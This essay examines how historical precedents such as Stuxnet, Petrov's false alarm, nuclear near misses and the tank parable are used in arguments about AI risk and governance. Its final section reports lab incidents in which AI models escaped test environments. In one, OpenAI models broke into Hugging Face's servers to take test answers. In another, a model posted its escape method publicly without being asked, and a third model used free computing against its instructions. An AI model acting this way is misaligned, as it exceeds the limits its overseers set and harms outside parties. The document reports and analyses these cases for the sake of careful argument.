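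In their example, a huge volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Imagine 1,000 planets in this position. On 500 there is no eruption. On the other 500 there is one, and people survive on 50 of them. Of the 550 planets that still have people, only 50, or about 9%, have an eruption in their past. With P as the chance of the catastrophe and Q as the chance of surviving it:

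true chance ÷ apparent chance = (1 − P + PQ) ÷ Q = 0.55 ÷ 0.1 = 5.5

The ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we "should have no confidence" in probabilities estimated from history for events that would certainly cause human extinction.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that survival is itself evidence of safety. Suppose people look back over ten periods, find one eruption, and want to know whether the chance of an eruption is 50% or 9% per period. Among planets whose people survived, that record is about four times as common where the chance is 50% as where it is 9%, which is the effect that worries Ćirković and colleagues. But people are 168 times as likely to survive ten periods where the chance is 9%. Taken together, the evidence favours 9% by about 39 to 1, exactly the same result as counting eruptions and ignoring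 this survival effect.

Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth's history and could have found the planet dead. Thomas argues that the Martian and the human should reach the same estimate, because they know the same facts about past eruptions. Thomas expects controversy over the argument's premise about how people should reason about chance events that affect how many observers exist. The argument is still persuasive, because what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, not on what they could have found instead.

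Even if Thomas were wrong, the shadow would matter little for nuclear war, because most imaginable nuclear wars would leave somebody alive to record them. If P is 50% and Q is 90%, the underestimate shrinks from a factor of 5.5 to 1.06, which is far smaller than the uncertainty about q. Ćirković and colleagues mention nuclear war as a possible existential threat but focus on natural disasters.

### From nuclear luck to AI

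The argument that the world survived nuclear weapons and will therefore probably survive AI relies on a record that cannot exclude a nuclear risk of 3% a year. The near misses also do not show that q was high, so they do not support the claim that the world survived only by luck and should not expect the same luck with AI. In *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015), Max Tegmark makes the safer claim that close calls prove the chance of accidental nuclear war is "not zero".

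Other arguments depend on a numerical estimate of the risk. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) considers how nuclear war could delay advanced AI, and lists forecasts from the autumn of 2022, when people feared that the war in Ukraine would turn nuclear. They range from 1.6%, for a nuclear war spreading beyond Ukraine within a year, to Tegmark's 17%, for an imminent global nuclear war. The forecasts cover somewhat different events, but using the highest instead of the lowest would make this cause of delay about ten times as likely.

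The record of AI itself is much shorter. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and four years without an AI catastrophe give a 95% upper confidence bound of about 53% on the annual risk. This bound assumes that the risk has stayed constant, but the systems of 2026 can do far more than those of 2022.

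## Judging whether a precedent carries over to AI

An accurate story can still be a poor guide to AI. Software did break centrifuges at Natanz, and Petrov did reject a false alarm, but these events don't establish whether states could stop a rival's AI project by sabotage, or whether people would reliably catch an AI's mistakes. Scholars of foreign policy have long studied how governments misapply the past, and two of their books offer methods that also work for AI.

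### Listing likenesses and differences

Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who both taught at Harvard, published *Thinking in Time* in 1986. They had seen officials jump straight to what to do in a crisis, using whichever past event they happened to remember. War on the Rocks' *A Framework for Foresight* describes their remedy, which comes down to a few written lists:

1. Write down what you know about the present situation, what is unclear and what you only presume.
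2. When someone compares it to a past event, list the likenesses and the differences.
3. If you have fewer than three of either, keep discussing the comparison before you use it.
4. For each presumption, ask what new evidence would change your mind.
5. Put odds on the outcome you expect.

Neustadt and May called the fourth step Alexander's question, after Russell Alexander, a public health professor. He asked it in 1976, when American officials were planning to vaccinate the whole country against swine flu.

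Neustadt and May use the Cuban missile crisis as their model of good practice. Some of Kennedy's advisers wanted a surprise air strike on Cuba, and others objected that this would resemble the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. The comparison helped turn Kennedy against an early strike. His advisers also considered the Suez crisis and the Berlin blockade, but dropped both as less instructive. Neustadt and May chose this example knowing that the crisis had ended without war, so it is weak evidence that careful comparison leads to good outcomes. War on the Rocks grants that it would be simplistic to credit the peaceful ending to good use of history. The lists are still worth making, because writing down assumptions lets others challenge them.

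### How leaders misuse comparisons

The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong, in *Analogies at War*, used interviews and declassified documents to study America's 1965 decisions to escalate the Vietnam War. In Khong's account, leaders use a historical comparison to define the situation, judge what is at stake and find a possible policy, and then to assess whether the policy will succeed, whether it is morally right and what could go wrong. A leader who thinks a comparison describes the situation well can easily accept the prediction of success drawn from it without examining that prediction separately.

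President Johnson's officials compared Vietnam to Korea, where American troops had held back a communist invasion but had also drawn China into the war. Khong thinks this comparison explains why Johnson chose gradual escalation over both withdrawal and the massive bombing that some generals wanted. France's defeat by Vietnamese forces at Dien Bien Phu in 1954 suggested that the United States might lose too, but that comparison had less influence.

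Khong blames two habits. People choose past cases that resemble the present on the surface, and once they have chosen one, they notice the evidence that fits it and discount the rest. A useful precaution is to look for a case that suggests the opposite policy and explain why it is less relevant.

Sceptics reply that leaders often make up their minds first and find a comparison later. Mumford (2015), in *Parallels, prescience and the past*, argues that this has become more common since the attacks of 11 September 2001. Supporters of the Iraq war compared Saddam Hussein to Hitler, while its opponents compared the war to Vietnam. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* likewise suggests that people who use historical comparisons are usually already committed to a view. Leaders have good reason to use them, since *Historical Analogies and Public Support for Foreign Policy Action* found in experiments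 that they increase Americans' confidence in their leaders' foreign policy decisions.

Khong's test is whether officials kept making the comparison in private, where they had no public to persuade. Readers of a policy paper can rarely apply this test, but they can ask whether the argument would still hold if the comparison were wrong.

### Too many comparisons to choose from

*AI Is Like...* (2023), by the AI law scholar Matthijs Maas, reviews 55 comparisons people use for AI and what each implies for policy. With so many available, an advocate of almost any policy can find one that fits. Michael Vermeer of RAND took a more disciplined approach in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024), which compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. For Vermeer, the choice among them depends on facts about AI that are still unsettled, such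 as how much harm it could do and whether building it takes physical assets that governments can monitor.

A comparison can also hold in one respect and fail in another. According to an article from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, Cold War ideas about deterrence are useful for thinking about AI, but a state would probably not know when its rival had reached superintelligence. In 1949, American and British aircraft fitted with paper filters collected radioactive dust from the first Soviet atomic test. Even with this evidence, some senior officials in Washington at first refused to believe that the American monopoly was over. A new AI system leaves no such dust, so lessons that depend on detecting the decisive moment carry over badly. The lesson about the danger of surprise still carries over well.

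### Stuxnet as a precedent for sabotaging AI

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that no great power would do nothing while a rival built a superintelligence, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would threaten to disrupt such a project, first through covert interference and then, if necessary, through open cyberattacks and strikes on data centres. The researchers hope this threat would make every state hold back, allowing time for inspections and agreements.

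Hendrycks and colleagues write only that Stuxnet "aimed" to sabotage Iran's nuclear program, which is true regardless of how much damage it did. Readers are more likely than the authors to assume that it succeeded.

It is easy to reach May's minimum of three likenesses. Uranium enrichment and advanced AI both depend on expensive, specialised equipment. Rival governments see both as a threat to the balance of power, and both kinds of plant run on software that an attacker might reach. The differences are more revealing:

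| | Iran's enrichment plant | A leading AI project | Effect on the case for sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Thousands of centrifuges of one old design | Different kinds of chips, possibly at several sites with different operators | Weaker |
| Preparation | An early version of the worm existed by 2007, about two years before the main losses | Attackers may have only months once the dangerous stage begins | Weaker |
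| Recovery | Iran replaced the broken machines | Developers can restart from a saved copy of the model | Weaker |
| Defence | Iran did not expect this kind of attack | Developers who expect sabotage can harden or spread out their computers | Weaker |
| Retaliation | Iran had no nuclear weapons | The United States and China both have them | Weaker |
| Value of a short delay | A few months mattered little in a program that lasted decades | Rivals may be only months apart | Stronger |
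| Exposure to air strikes | The centrifuge halls were underground | The largest data centres are hard to bury | Stronger, for strikes |

Wildeford and Delaney, two of the proposal's critics, estimate that China was only about six months behind the United States in 2025. Most later estimates put the delay caused by Stuxnet at months. If the gap between the countries is still about six months when the dangerous stage begins, a similar delay to the leading AI project could let a rival catch up. A delay too short to count as a success against Iran could therefore be long enough against an AI project, if the attacker wants only to remove the project's lead and not to stop it for good.

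Another difference is that the makers of Stuxnet kept it secret, and a threat can deter a government only if that government knows about it. Iran also went on enriching uranium after the worm became public. Stuxnet is therefore evidence that covert sabotage can do damage, but not that fear of sabotage makes a state hold back.

### The same worm as evidence against MAIM

The governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to prevent superintelligence altogether, uses Stuxnet to argue that sabotaging AI chips would have a limited effect. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that the worm probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have affected. The team expects that an attack on AI chips would also miss most of its targets, because operators could turn off the power when they noticed it.

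This inference is weaker if Langner is right that the attackers wanted to wear out the machines gradually, because they then chose not to break as many as they could. The 11% figure would reflect their caution, and an attacker in a hurry might do far more damage.

MIRI's better argument is that developers constantly measure a model's performance during training, so they would probably notice interference and could go back to the last good version. Ordinary breakdowns offer a way to check this. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in one 54-day stretch of training, most of them due to faulty hardware, but still used more than 90% of the time productively. Sabotage would be better targeted than random breakdowns and could destroy equipment that takes months to replace. But these records provide evidence of how AI projects recover from damage,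 which the centrifuge case cannot.

MIRI also draws on war games in which players representing the United States and China sabotaged each other's AI projects. The attacks slowed both sides but never stopped either. MIRI admits the sample is limited, and the results also depend on what the games' designers assumed about sabotage.

Sabotage could also work through distrust. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that China might hide malicious code in an American model, or merely claim to have done so. The United States might then be afraid to use the model for military purposes. Gus Weiss hoped for the same effect when he proposed passing doctored technology to the KGB. Saved copies of a model would help less against this, because developers might not know which copy was clean.

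### The wider dispute over MAIM

Most criticism of MAIM has little to do with worms. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that nuclear deterrence worked because everyone could recognise an attack, identify the attacker and expect devastating retaliation. AI progress, by contrast, comes in small steps, so no single step clearly justifies an attack. Developers could also hide their work, rebuild a damaged data centre or move training elsewhere. The attacker would also risk retaliation, since in 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

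Three RAND analysts, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that the threat of sabotage gives a state little reason to stop its AI program. The state would lose about as much by giving up the program as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well carry on and hope that the attack fails. In a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr adds that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also repeats the group's warning about a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other for signs that it cannot read reliably.

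In September 2025, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, his colleague at the Center for AI Safety, answered the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They say the comparison with nuclear deterrence was a teaching aid and the argument rests on "AI's unique features". They think critics wrongly judge MAIM as a threat of retaliation. Under MAIM, they argue, a state would sabotage a project before it succeeded, so the attacker would not need to survive a first strike and the victim would not need to know who was responsible. They propose fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors, as an activity that would justify disruption. They also argue that most of the dangers the critics describe come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM.

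Their answer on retaliation and attribution is convincing, but their answer to the RAND argument about costs is weaker. They reply that the threat is still useful if a rival carries on, because the rival would have to spend money on protection and might choose less risky methods. That may be right, but slowing a rival down achieves less than deterring it. They also say they don't expect a state facing such a response to press on regardless in practice, but Stuxnet offers no support for this prediction.

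Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence can work without precise limits, since no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. As with the long nuclear peace, the absence of an attack doesn't show that deterrence worked. Rivals may have feared retaliation, but they may also have lacked the ability or a strong enough reason to attack.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to make states accept inspections. But MIRI also points out that a state needs to know what its rival is doing before it can make a credible threat, and that it may not find out without inspections. Spying might supply enough information at first. MIRI would prefer to set limits much earlier, on chip factories or large concentrations of computing power, which outsiders can observe more easily.

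### How much depends on Stuxnet

Very little of this dispute depends on Stuxnet. Hendrycks and Khoja do not mention it in their reply, and Wildeford and Delaney make their case against MAIM without it. If the worm had never existed, Hendrycks and colleagues could have used the 2007 experiment in which researchers damaged a generator by computer as their example instead.

Delaney's review makes it easier to see where the disagreement lies. Delaney reduces the proposal to three premises, and assumes for simplicity that the United States is ahead and China is the attacker. China must expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence (about 70% likely, in Delaney's view). It must then carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60%), and the United States must back down rather than risk a world war (60%):

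0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25%

These are personal judgements, and the result would rise to 39% if each were ten points higher and fall to 15% if each were ten points lower. Stuxnet is mainly relevant to whether sabotage could cause a six-month delay, and it is only rough evidence of that, for the reasons in the table. It isn't evidence of what Chinese leaders would believe or whether an American president would back down.

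In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja invoke Iran in another way, describing MAIM as "analogous to the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts". Anyone who accepts that comparison has to consider the whole campaign, in which sabotage failed to end Iran's enrichment and air strikes followed. A supporter of MAIM could say that this is how escalation should work when milder measures fail. A critic could answer that the milder measures did fail, and that China can retaliate in ways that Iran could not.

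States' choices could also make the precedent less relevant over time. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, by the RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026), recommends making the AI industry resilient so that attacks on it would achieve less. Mazarr suggests hiding and dispersing parts of it. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that rivals might see such hardening as a hostile act. If governments hardened the industry anyway, AI projects would have even less in common with Natanz.

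### Petrov and the human in the loop

People often use Petrov's story to support keeping a human in the loop, which roughly means requiring a person to check a machine's output before anyone acts on it. Neustadt and May's first list separates what is known, unclear and presumed. We know that Petrov correctly reported a false alarm. It is unclear what would have happened if he had reported an attack, and Podvig argues that the Soviet Union would not have launched. The case for a human in the loop also presumes that other people in Petrov's position would usually do as he did.

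One case cannot show this, for the same reason that a run of peaceful years cannot show that the risk of war is low. If operators reject a share *r* of false alarms, a perfect record over *n* alarms excludes, with 95% confidence, only values of *r* below:

0.05^(1/n)

For Petrov alone, *n* is 1 and the limit is 5%, so his conduct is compatible with nine in ten officers believing the computer. In 1979 and 1980, four American warnings reached a Threat Assessment Conference, and each time officers rightly concluded that no attack was under way. Adding these cases raises the limit to about 55%. But those officers worked in groups and could consult other sensors, so their cases are not really like Petrov's. Petrov's case is also famous because it ended well, which makes it a poor sample of how officers respond to such warnings.

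Experiments give a better idea of how often people catch a machine's mistakes. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some students had a computer aid that was highly reliable but sometimes failed to announce an event. They responded correctly to 59% of the events it missed, while students without the aid responded correctly to 97% of the same events.

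Experts make similar mistakes. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong:

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
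| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment included more bad suggestions than a good system would produce, and trusting a machine that is usually right can be sensible. The figures also don't carry over directly to nuclear warnings, because an officer who knows that a mistake could start a war may be more sceptical than a radiologist sorting scans. But they do show that having a person check a machine's output is a much weaker safeguard than the Petrov story suggests.

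People overseeing military computers have also made fatal mistakes. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. Its crew believed the system and fired, killing both airmen. In July 1988, the computer on the cruiser USS Vincennes correctly recorded that an Iranian airliner was climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them, and the captain ordered an attack that killed 290 people. An advocate of automation could cite the Vincennes, just as others cite Petrov in support of human judgment.

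These cases suggest when a human check works. Petrov knew his computer's flaws, and his job was to question its warnings. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and little reason to doubt the system. A government that wants people to catch a machine's errors therefore has to give them time, information from another source, and permission to disagree with the machine. It also has to test them with realistic false alarms, or it won't know how many they catch.

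Where the person sits in the process matters. The Modern War Institute reports a criticism by Herbert Lin of Stanford University that governments rarely define what they mean by a human in the loop. It is often unclear whether their promises cover the assessment of early warnings or only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Petrov assessed early warnings, a job that a government could automate entirely while still keeping a promise that a human would decide on any launch. The leader making the decision might then see only the machine's conclusion, with nobody like Petrov to question it.

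Simulations also provide some direct evidence of how AI systems behave in a crisis. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) discusses a King's College London study in which language models resorted to nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. This result is a better reason to keep such models away from launch decisions than a guess about what an AI would have done in 1983, although a simulation can't show what a system designed for real use would do. The commentary, however, argues that people worry too much about AI launching nuclear weapons and neglect more realistic threats.

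### Leaving the story out

A simple way to test an argument from precedent is to remove the story and see whether the rest still makes sense. Without Stuxnet, the case for MAIM is that advanced AI needs large data centres which rivals can find and damage, and that repairs would take longer than the leader's advantage lasts. Engineers and intelligence analysts can examine each part of that claim and might find it false, but new discoveries about Natanz would not settle whether it is true.

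The case for human control also holds without the Petrov anecdote. A person with separate information and enough time will catch some of a machine's errors, and waiting for that person adds little risk if a country's forces can survive an attack. Researchers can measure how many errors people catch, and planners can work out how long their forces can safely wait.

An argument is strongest when it states its mechanism in this way and does not depend on the story. The story can then make the danger easier to imagine, and the argument still holds if a witness changes his account, as Thomas Reed did.

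## Keeping, qualifying or replacing a story

A writer who checks a famous story can usually confirm only part of it. Whether to keep, qualify or replace the story depends on which part the argument needs. It helps to write down the claim the story is meant to support, and then the least that must have happened for that claim to be true.

If good evidence supports the part of the story that the argument needs, the writer can keep the story. If the evidence supports only a narrower claim, and that claim is enough for the argument, the writer should qualify the story. If a documented case makes the same point, the writer should use it instead of the doubtful one. If the argument needs a part that the evidence doesn't support, and no other case supplies it, the writer has to drop the story and the sentence that relied on it.

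The same story can therefore survive in one argument and fail in another:

| Story | What the argument needs | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | Software can break machinery | Keep |
| Stuxnet | Sabotage can stop a national program | Drop |
| Siberian pipeline | Software can break machinery | Replace with Stuxnet |
| Siberian pipeline | Doctored goods can get into a rival's equipment | Qualify, leaving out the explosion |
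| Petrov | Warning systems can report missiles that do not exist | Keep |
| Petrov | A different report would have started a war | Drop |
| Trinity odds | Physicists once set a numerical limit on the risk of catastrophe | Drop |
| Tank network | A network can learn an accidental feature of its examples | Replace with Dietterich's insects |

Keeping the sound part of a story means cutting the rest, because true details can make a false one easier to believe. *Dressing-up disinformation* reports three online experiments with 817 people that found this effect. The research is about deliberate deception, but an honest writer can also mix true and false details. For example, Vetrov's documents and the expelled diplomats are real, and they make the pipeline explosion easier to believe.

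### Do stories persuade better than numbers?

Stories are, on average, no more persuasive than statistics, though writers may keep a doubtful story because they expect it to be more persuasive. In a meta-analysis, Xu (2023) pooled 50 studies that compared the two directly, with 65 experimental comparisons and 13,113 participants. The average correlation between the type of evidence and how far it persuaded people was 0.016 (95% confidence interval −0.014 to 0.045), where 0 means no relationship.

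That average combines studies that measured different outcomes. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (2015), a meta-analysis on health campaigns, found that statistics influenced beliefs and attitudes more, while stories influenced intentions more. *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (Choi, Chen and Guo, 2025) found that stories in environmental messages increased both people's sense of risk and their intention to act. A story is less useful to a writer who wants readers to estimate a danger accurately than to one who wants them to act on it.

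Stories also last longer in memory. In experiments by Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2024), described in *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, statistics changed beliefs more at first but lost 73% of their effect within a day, while stories lost only 32%. Suppose that a statistic moves someone's estimate by 10 points and a story moves it by 6. A day later:

statistic: 10 × (1 − 0.73) = 2.7 points

story: 6 × (1 − 0.32) ≈ 4.1 points

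This is a good reason to put a true story next to a number, and to check the story first, because a false one may stay with readers just as long.

### What a correction leaves behind

Correcting a false claim reduces its influence but does not eliminate it. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that a small influence remained after correction (a correlation of −0.05), which was only just statistically significant.

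According to Walter and Tukachinsky, a correction works better when it comes from the source of the false claim. It works less well when that source was credible, when people have heard the claim many times or when the correction comes late. Colonel Hamilton withdrew his drone story himself within about ten days, which is close to the best case. Reed, a former Secretary of the Air Force, told the pipeline story, and people repeated it for years before he admitted his doubts.

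A dispute over how well corrections work shows how easily researchers can misread one another. *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation* (Chan and Albarracín, 2023) reported that attempts to debunk false scientific claims were "on average, not successful". The average effect was d = 0.19, where d is a difference measured in standard deviations, and was not statistically distinguishable from zero. *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (Butler, DeGutis and colleagues, 2025) objected that this average combined two different things.

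Chan and Albarracín pooled two effects, after giving the second a minus sign. The first was the correction effect, the difference between people who saw only the false claim and people who also saw a correction. The second was the remaining effect of the false claim, the difference between corrected people and people who had never seen it. If a false claim moves beliefs by 10 points and a correction moves them back by 5, the two effects are +5 and −5, which average to zero even though the correction removed half the error.

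In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Chan and Albarracín (2025) defended the combined measure as a test of whether corrections eliminate a false belief rather than merely reduce it. They also reported the correction effect separately, as d = 0.39. If beliefs follow a normal curve, about 65% of people who saw only the false claim would believe it more strongly than the average corrected person. The two teams still disagree about how often other researchers misread the original result: of 52 citing papers, Butler and colleagues counted 18 that used it as evidence that corrections are ineffective, while Chan and Albarracín counted six. Both teams have a stake in the count, but by either count, some researchers took a paper about incomplete corrections to mean that corrections fail.

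Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026), in *Learning From False Stories*, tested whether a story is harder to discard than a bare judgement. They asked 1,500 people to guess what share of analysts had rated a hypothetical company positively, starting from 50%. Participants saw one analyst's verdict, either alone or with a paragraph-long explanation that they read or watched. Some then learned that the verdict was about a different company, so they should have gone back to 50%. On average, those who had seen only the verdict stayed 1.3 percentage points away from 50%, in the direction of the verdict. Those who had also received the explanation stayed 4.2 points away.

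In another experiment, people knew before they saw the story that it was irrelevant, but it still shifted their views by 3.5 points. When the researchers replaced the glowing or damning explanations with neutral ones, the extra effect was no longer statistically significant. About a third of the average effect came from people who said the story had not influenced them. The shifts are small, the companies were imaginary, and nobody had a prior opinion to defend, so the figures may not apply to nuclear history. Still, they suggest that adding "this may not be true" to a vivid story will not fully cancel its effect, and that a plainer telling would mislead readers less.

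### Experiments on messages about AI

Readers respond to alarming material about AI, although recent experiments don't separate the effect of a historical comparison from that of the rest of the text. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, had 97 people read excerpts from articles about catastrophic risks, including one with the warning that AI's capabilities "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". Afterwards the readers had a worse view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The results were inconclusive on whether they became more worried about losing control of AI.

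This part of the study had no comparison group. The questions about safety testing also differed before and after the reading, which may explain some of that change. In the main part, 718 people read neutral articles about AI in either human-like or plainer wording, and the wording made little or no difference to their views. Hou and colleagues suggest that the substance of a text matters more than its style, at least in a single session.

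Examples from one field can also change what people want done about the whole technology. In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), people who read about deceptive uses of AI in elections were more likely to support a complete stop to AI development and use. Even in the control group, 39% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats supported a stop.

Campaigners disagree about which stories to tell. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that harms close to home, such as lost jobs, engage the public better than talk of extinction. They work in advocacy, so they know the field but also have a strategy to promote. Extinction stories do not seem to make people less concerned about AI's present harms, though this is a common fear. According to DIZH, a Zurich research initiative, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi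 found no such effect from dramatic warnings in three experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain.

### Is a labelled parable good enough?

Several writers who doubted the tank story have told it anyway, because they thought it illustrated something true. Yudkowsky called it a parable that shows one of the most fundamental problems in the field. The computer scientist Blay Whitby introduced it in a beginner's guide as "a famous AI urban myth" that might make a point clearer. They argue that the mechanism is real and that students remember the tanks. A teller who admits that the story may be false also doesn't deceive anyone.

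The parable has even led to useful work. A 2017 paper on a tool for inspecting image classifiers quoted Yudkowsky's version to explain why people needed the tool. The paper then reported a test on a modern network using a picture of a tank, in which covering the sky made no difference to the result but covering the treads did.

Gwern, who reports that test, still thinks people should stop telling the story. Students can't learn from a myth how common or serious the problem is, and researchers need real cases to test their detection tools on. The story also makes AI systems look like toys whose mistakes are obvious and funny once somebody looks at the photographs. Gwern is more worried about systems that competently pursue a badly chosen goal, a problem that better photographs would not solve. For instance, a boat-racing program trained by OpenAI went round in circles collecting points and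 never finished the race.

Labels can also be weaker than their writers intend. In 2017 the *New York Times* called the tank story "a classic parable" but then told it in the past tense, saying that the Army trained a program that reached 100% accuracy. A reader who missed the word "parable" would have taken the story for history. "Imagine a network" is a safer opening because it makes the label part of the sentence.

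Gwern's position is stronger, mainly because real replacements are easy to find. Besides Dietterich's insects, Gwern lists a contest to classify fish in photographs, where software could predict the type of fish from the boat in the picture. In another case, a network meant to diagnose injuries from X-rays used the annotations on them to identify the hospital, which helped it predict the injury because hospitals specialise in different ones. These cases are as easy to follow as the tank story, but they do not show that such errors are frequent either, and Gwern notes that standard tests caught most of the known examples. A parable makes more sense where no real case could exist yet, as with a machine far more capable than any today, provided the writer presents it as a thought experiment from the start.

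### When an opponent finds the error

An error in an example lets critics discuss the example instead of the argument. For example, when the OpenAI researcher who feared a race with China brought up the Trinity test, the reply was about physics and history. Someone who mocks fears about AI by citing the Bavarian doctors' report on railways runs the same risk.

The larger cost is to claims that readers can't check for themselves. Suppose, with invented figures, that careful writers get 2% of their examples wrong and careless ones 30%, and that a reader thinks a writer is equally likely to be either. Before checking anything, the reader should expect 16% of the examples to be wrong. If the first one the reader checks turns out to be false, the likelihood ratio is 30 ÷ 2, or 15 to 1 in favour of a careless writer. The expected error rate for each remaining example then rises to:

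(15 ÷ 16) × 30% + (1 ÷ 16) × 2% ≈ 28%

Real readers may be more forgiving, especially towards writers they already agree with. The experiments on corrections described above do not settle this, because they measured belief in the false claim rather than trust in the person who made it. A writer can avoid most of the loss of trust by stating the doubt first, because a critic who then points it out has not caught an error.

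### Three passages rewritten

A writer can also be too cautious. For example, saying that Petrov "allegedly" rejected an alarm would understate good evidence. The aim in these invented passages is to make the strongest claim the evidence allows.

The first concerns the pipeline. Before:

> In 1982 the CIA blew up a Soviet gas pipeline with doctored software, causing the largest non-nuclear explosion ever seen from space. Any country that buys its AI chips abroad could be next.

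After:

> In the early 1980s the CIA passed doctored technology to Soviet agents who were stealing Western designs. Gus Weiss, who proposed the operation, later wrote that altered computer chips had got into Soviet military equipment. A country that cannot check how its AI chips were made could be sabotaged in the same way.

The new version is less dramatic but closer to the argument, which was about chips. Adding "reportedly" to the claim that the CIA blew up a pipeline would not have been enough, because readers would still picture the explosion. A writer who needs an example of physical destruction can use Stuxnet.

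The second passage is about Petrov. Before:

> In 1983 a Soviet computer called for a nuclear strike, and one man refused to press the button. If an AI had been in his chair, none of us would be here.

After:

In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles that did not exist, and its computer rated the warning as highly reliable. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in command, doubted it and correctly told his superiors that the alarm was false. Specialists disagree about whether a different report could have led to war, but automating his job would remove a human check that worked that night.

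The rewritten passage leaves out the button, which Petrov never had, but still describes his good judgement and states the dispute in one sentence. Its conclusion is about a human check, so it holds whether or not Podvig is right.

The third uses the Trinity odds. Before:

> Scientists calculated a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and went ahead because that was below their limit. AI companies should accept the same limit.

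After:

Before the first atomic test, physicists asked whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and their calculations persuaded the leading theorists that it could not. A 1946 report sets out the reasoning. It compares the energy that burning air would gain with the energy it would lose, and finds that the fire would die out even on pessimistic assumptions. AI companies should write down a similar argument about the disasters they fear before they build the system.

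The number is gone here, and so is the recommendation that depended on it. A writer who wants a numerical limit for AI can still propose one but has to defend it directly, as Kent did.

### Newer cases from the laboratories

AI companies now document failures of their own systems, and some of these can replace older or doubtful stories. One from July 2026 could replace the story of Hamilton's drone. OpenAI was testing two models on computer security problems in an environment that was supposed to be closed off from the internet. According to the company's account, which Saunders describes in the newsletter article *AIPolitics 25*, the models got out, broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and took the answers to the test. OpenAI wrote that the models had gone to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal".

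The case has better support than Hamilton's because two companies reported the break-in separately. Hugging Face detected it and published a notice on 16 July, before it knew whose system was responsible. OpenAI identified its models as the cause on 21 July. But only OpenAI has records of what happened inside the test, so that part of the account still has a single source.

It is less clear what the incident proves. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' tendency to refuse such tasks, and security specialists blamed the company for building a poor enclosure. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, said that the model "was doing what it was asked". Redwood Research, an AI safety group, replied that the public version of the test's instructions rules out solving a problem by unrelated means, though OpenAI has not published the instructions it used. The safest claim is that models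 trying to pass a test broke through limits people had set and attacked an outside company. This shows that such behavior is possible, but it does not show that the models wanted to be free or would have defied a person who told them to stop, as Hamilton's drone supposedly did.

Anthropic's account of an early version of its Mythos Preview model needs a different qualification. A simulated user instructed the model to escape from a secured test environment and message the researcher in charge. The model escaped and emailed the researcher, who was eating a sandwich in a park. Leaving out the instruction makes it sound as if the model decided to escape on its own. The model then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites, which nobody had asked it to do. A writer who wants an example of unrequested behaviour should use the posting, and should still mention the instruction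 to escape.

A laboratory telling such a story may want to seem candid or to advertise how capable its models are, and it may leave out its own mistakes. The victim can also have an interest in how the story is told. Hugging Face advised other companies to keep a capable model that they could run on their own computers, and distributing such models is its business. Some cases come from outsiders. The evaluation group METR documented one in which an Anthropic model ran out of paid computing credit during a test and used free computing it found online, while recognising that this broke its instructions.

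Retelling is already simplifying the July incident. Saunders opens with a single AI that "decided the test was hard", but OpenAI was testing two models, and the passages quoted from its account describe no such decision. Writers using these cases should work from the companies' own reports and note their dates, since later investigations may change the story.

### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer can put these questions to any historical example:

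1. Which sentence of the argument would fail if the story were false?
2. Who told the story first, and how could that person have known?
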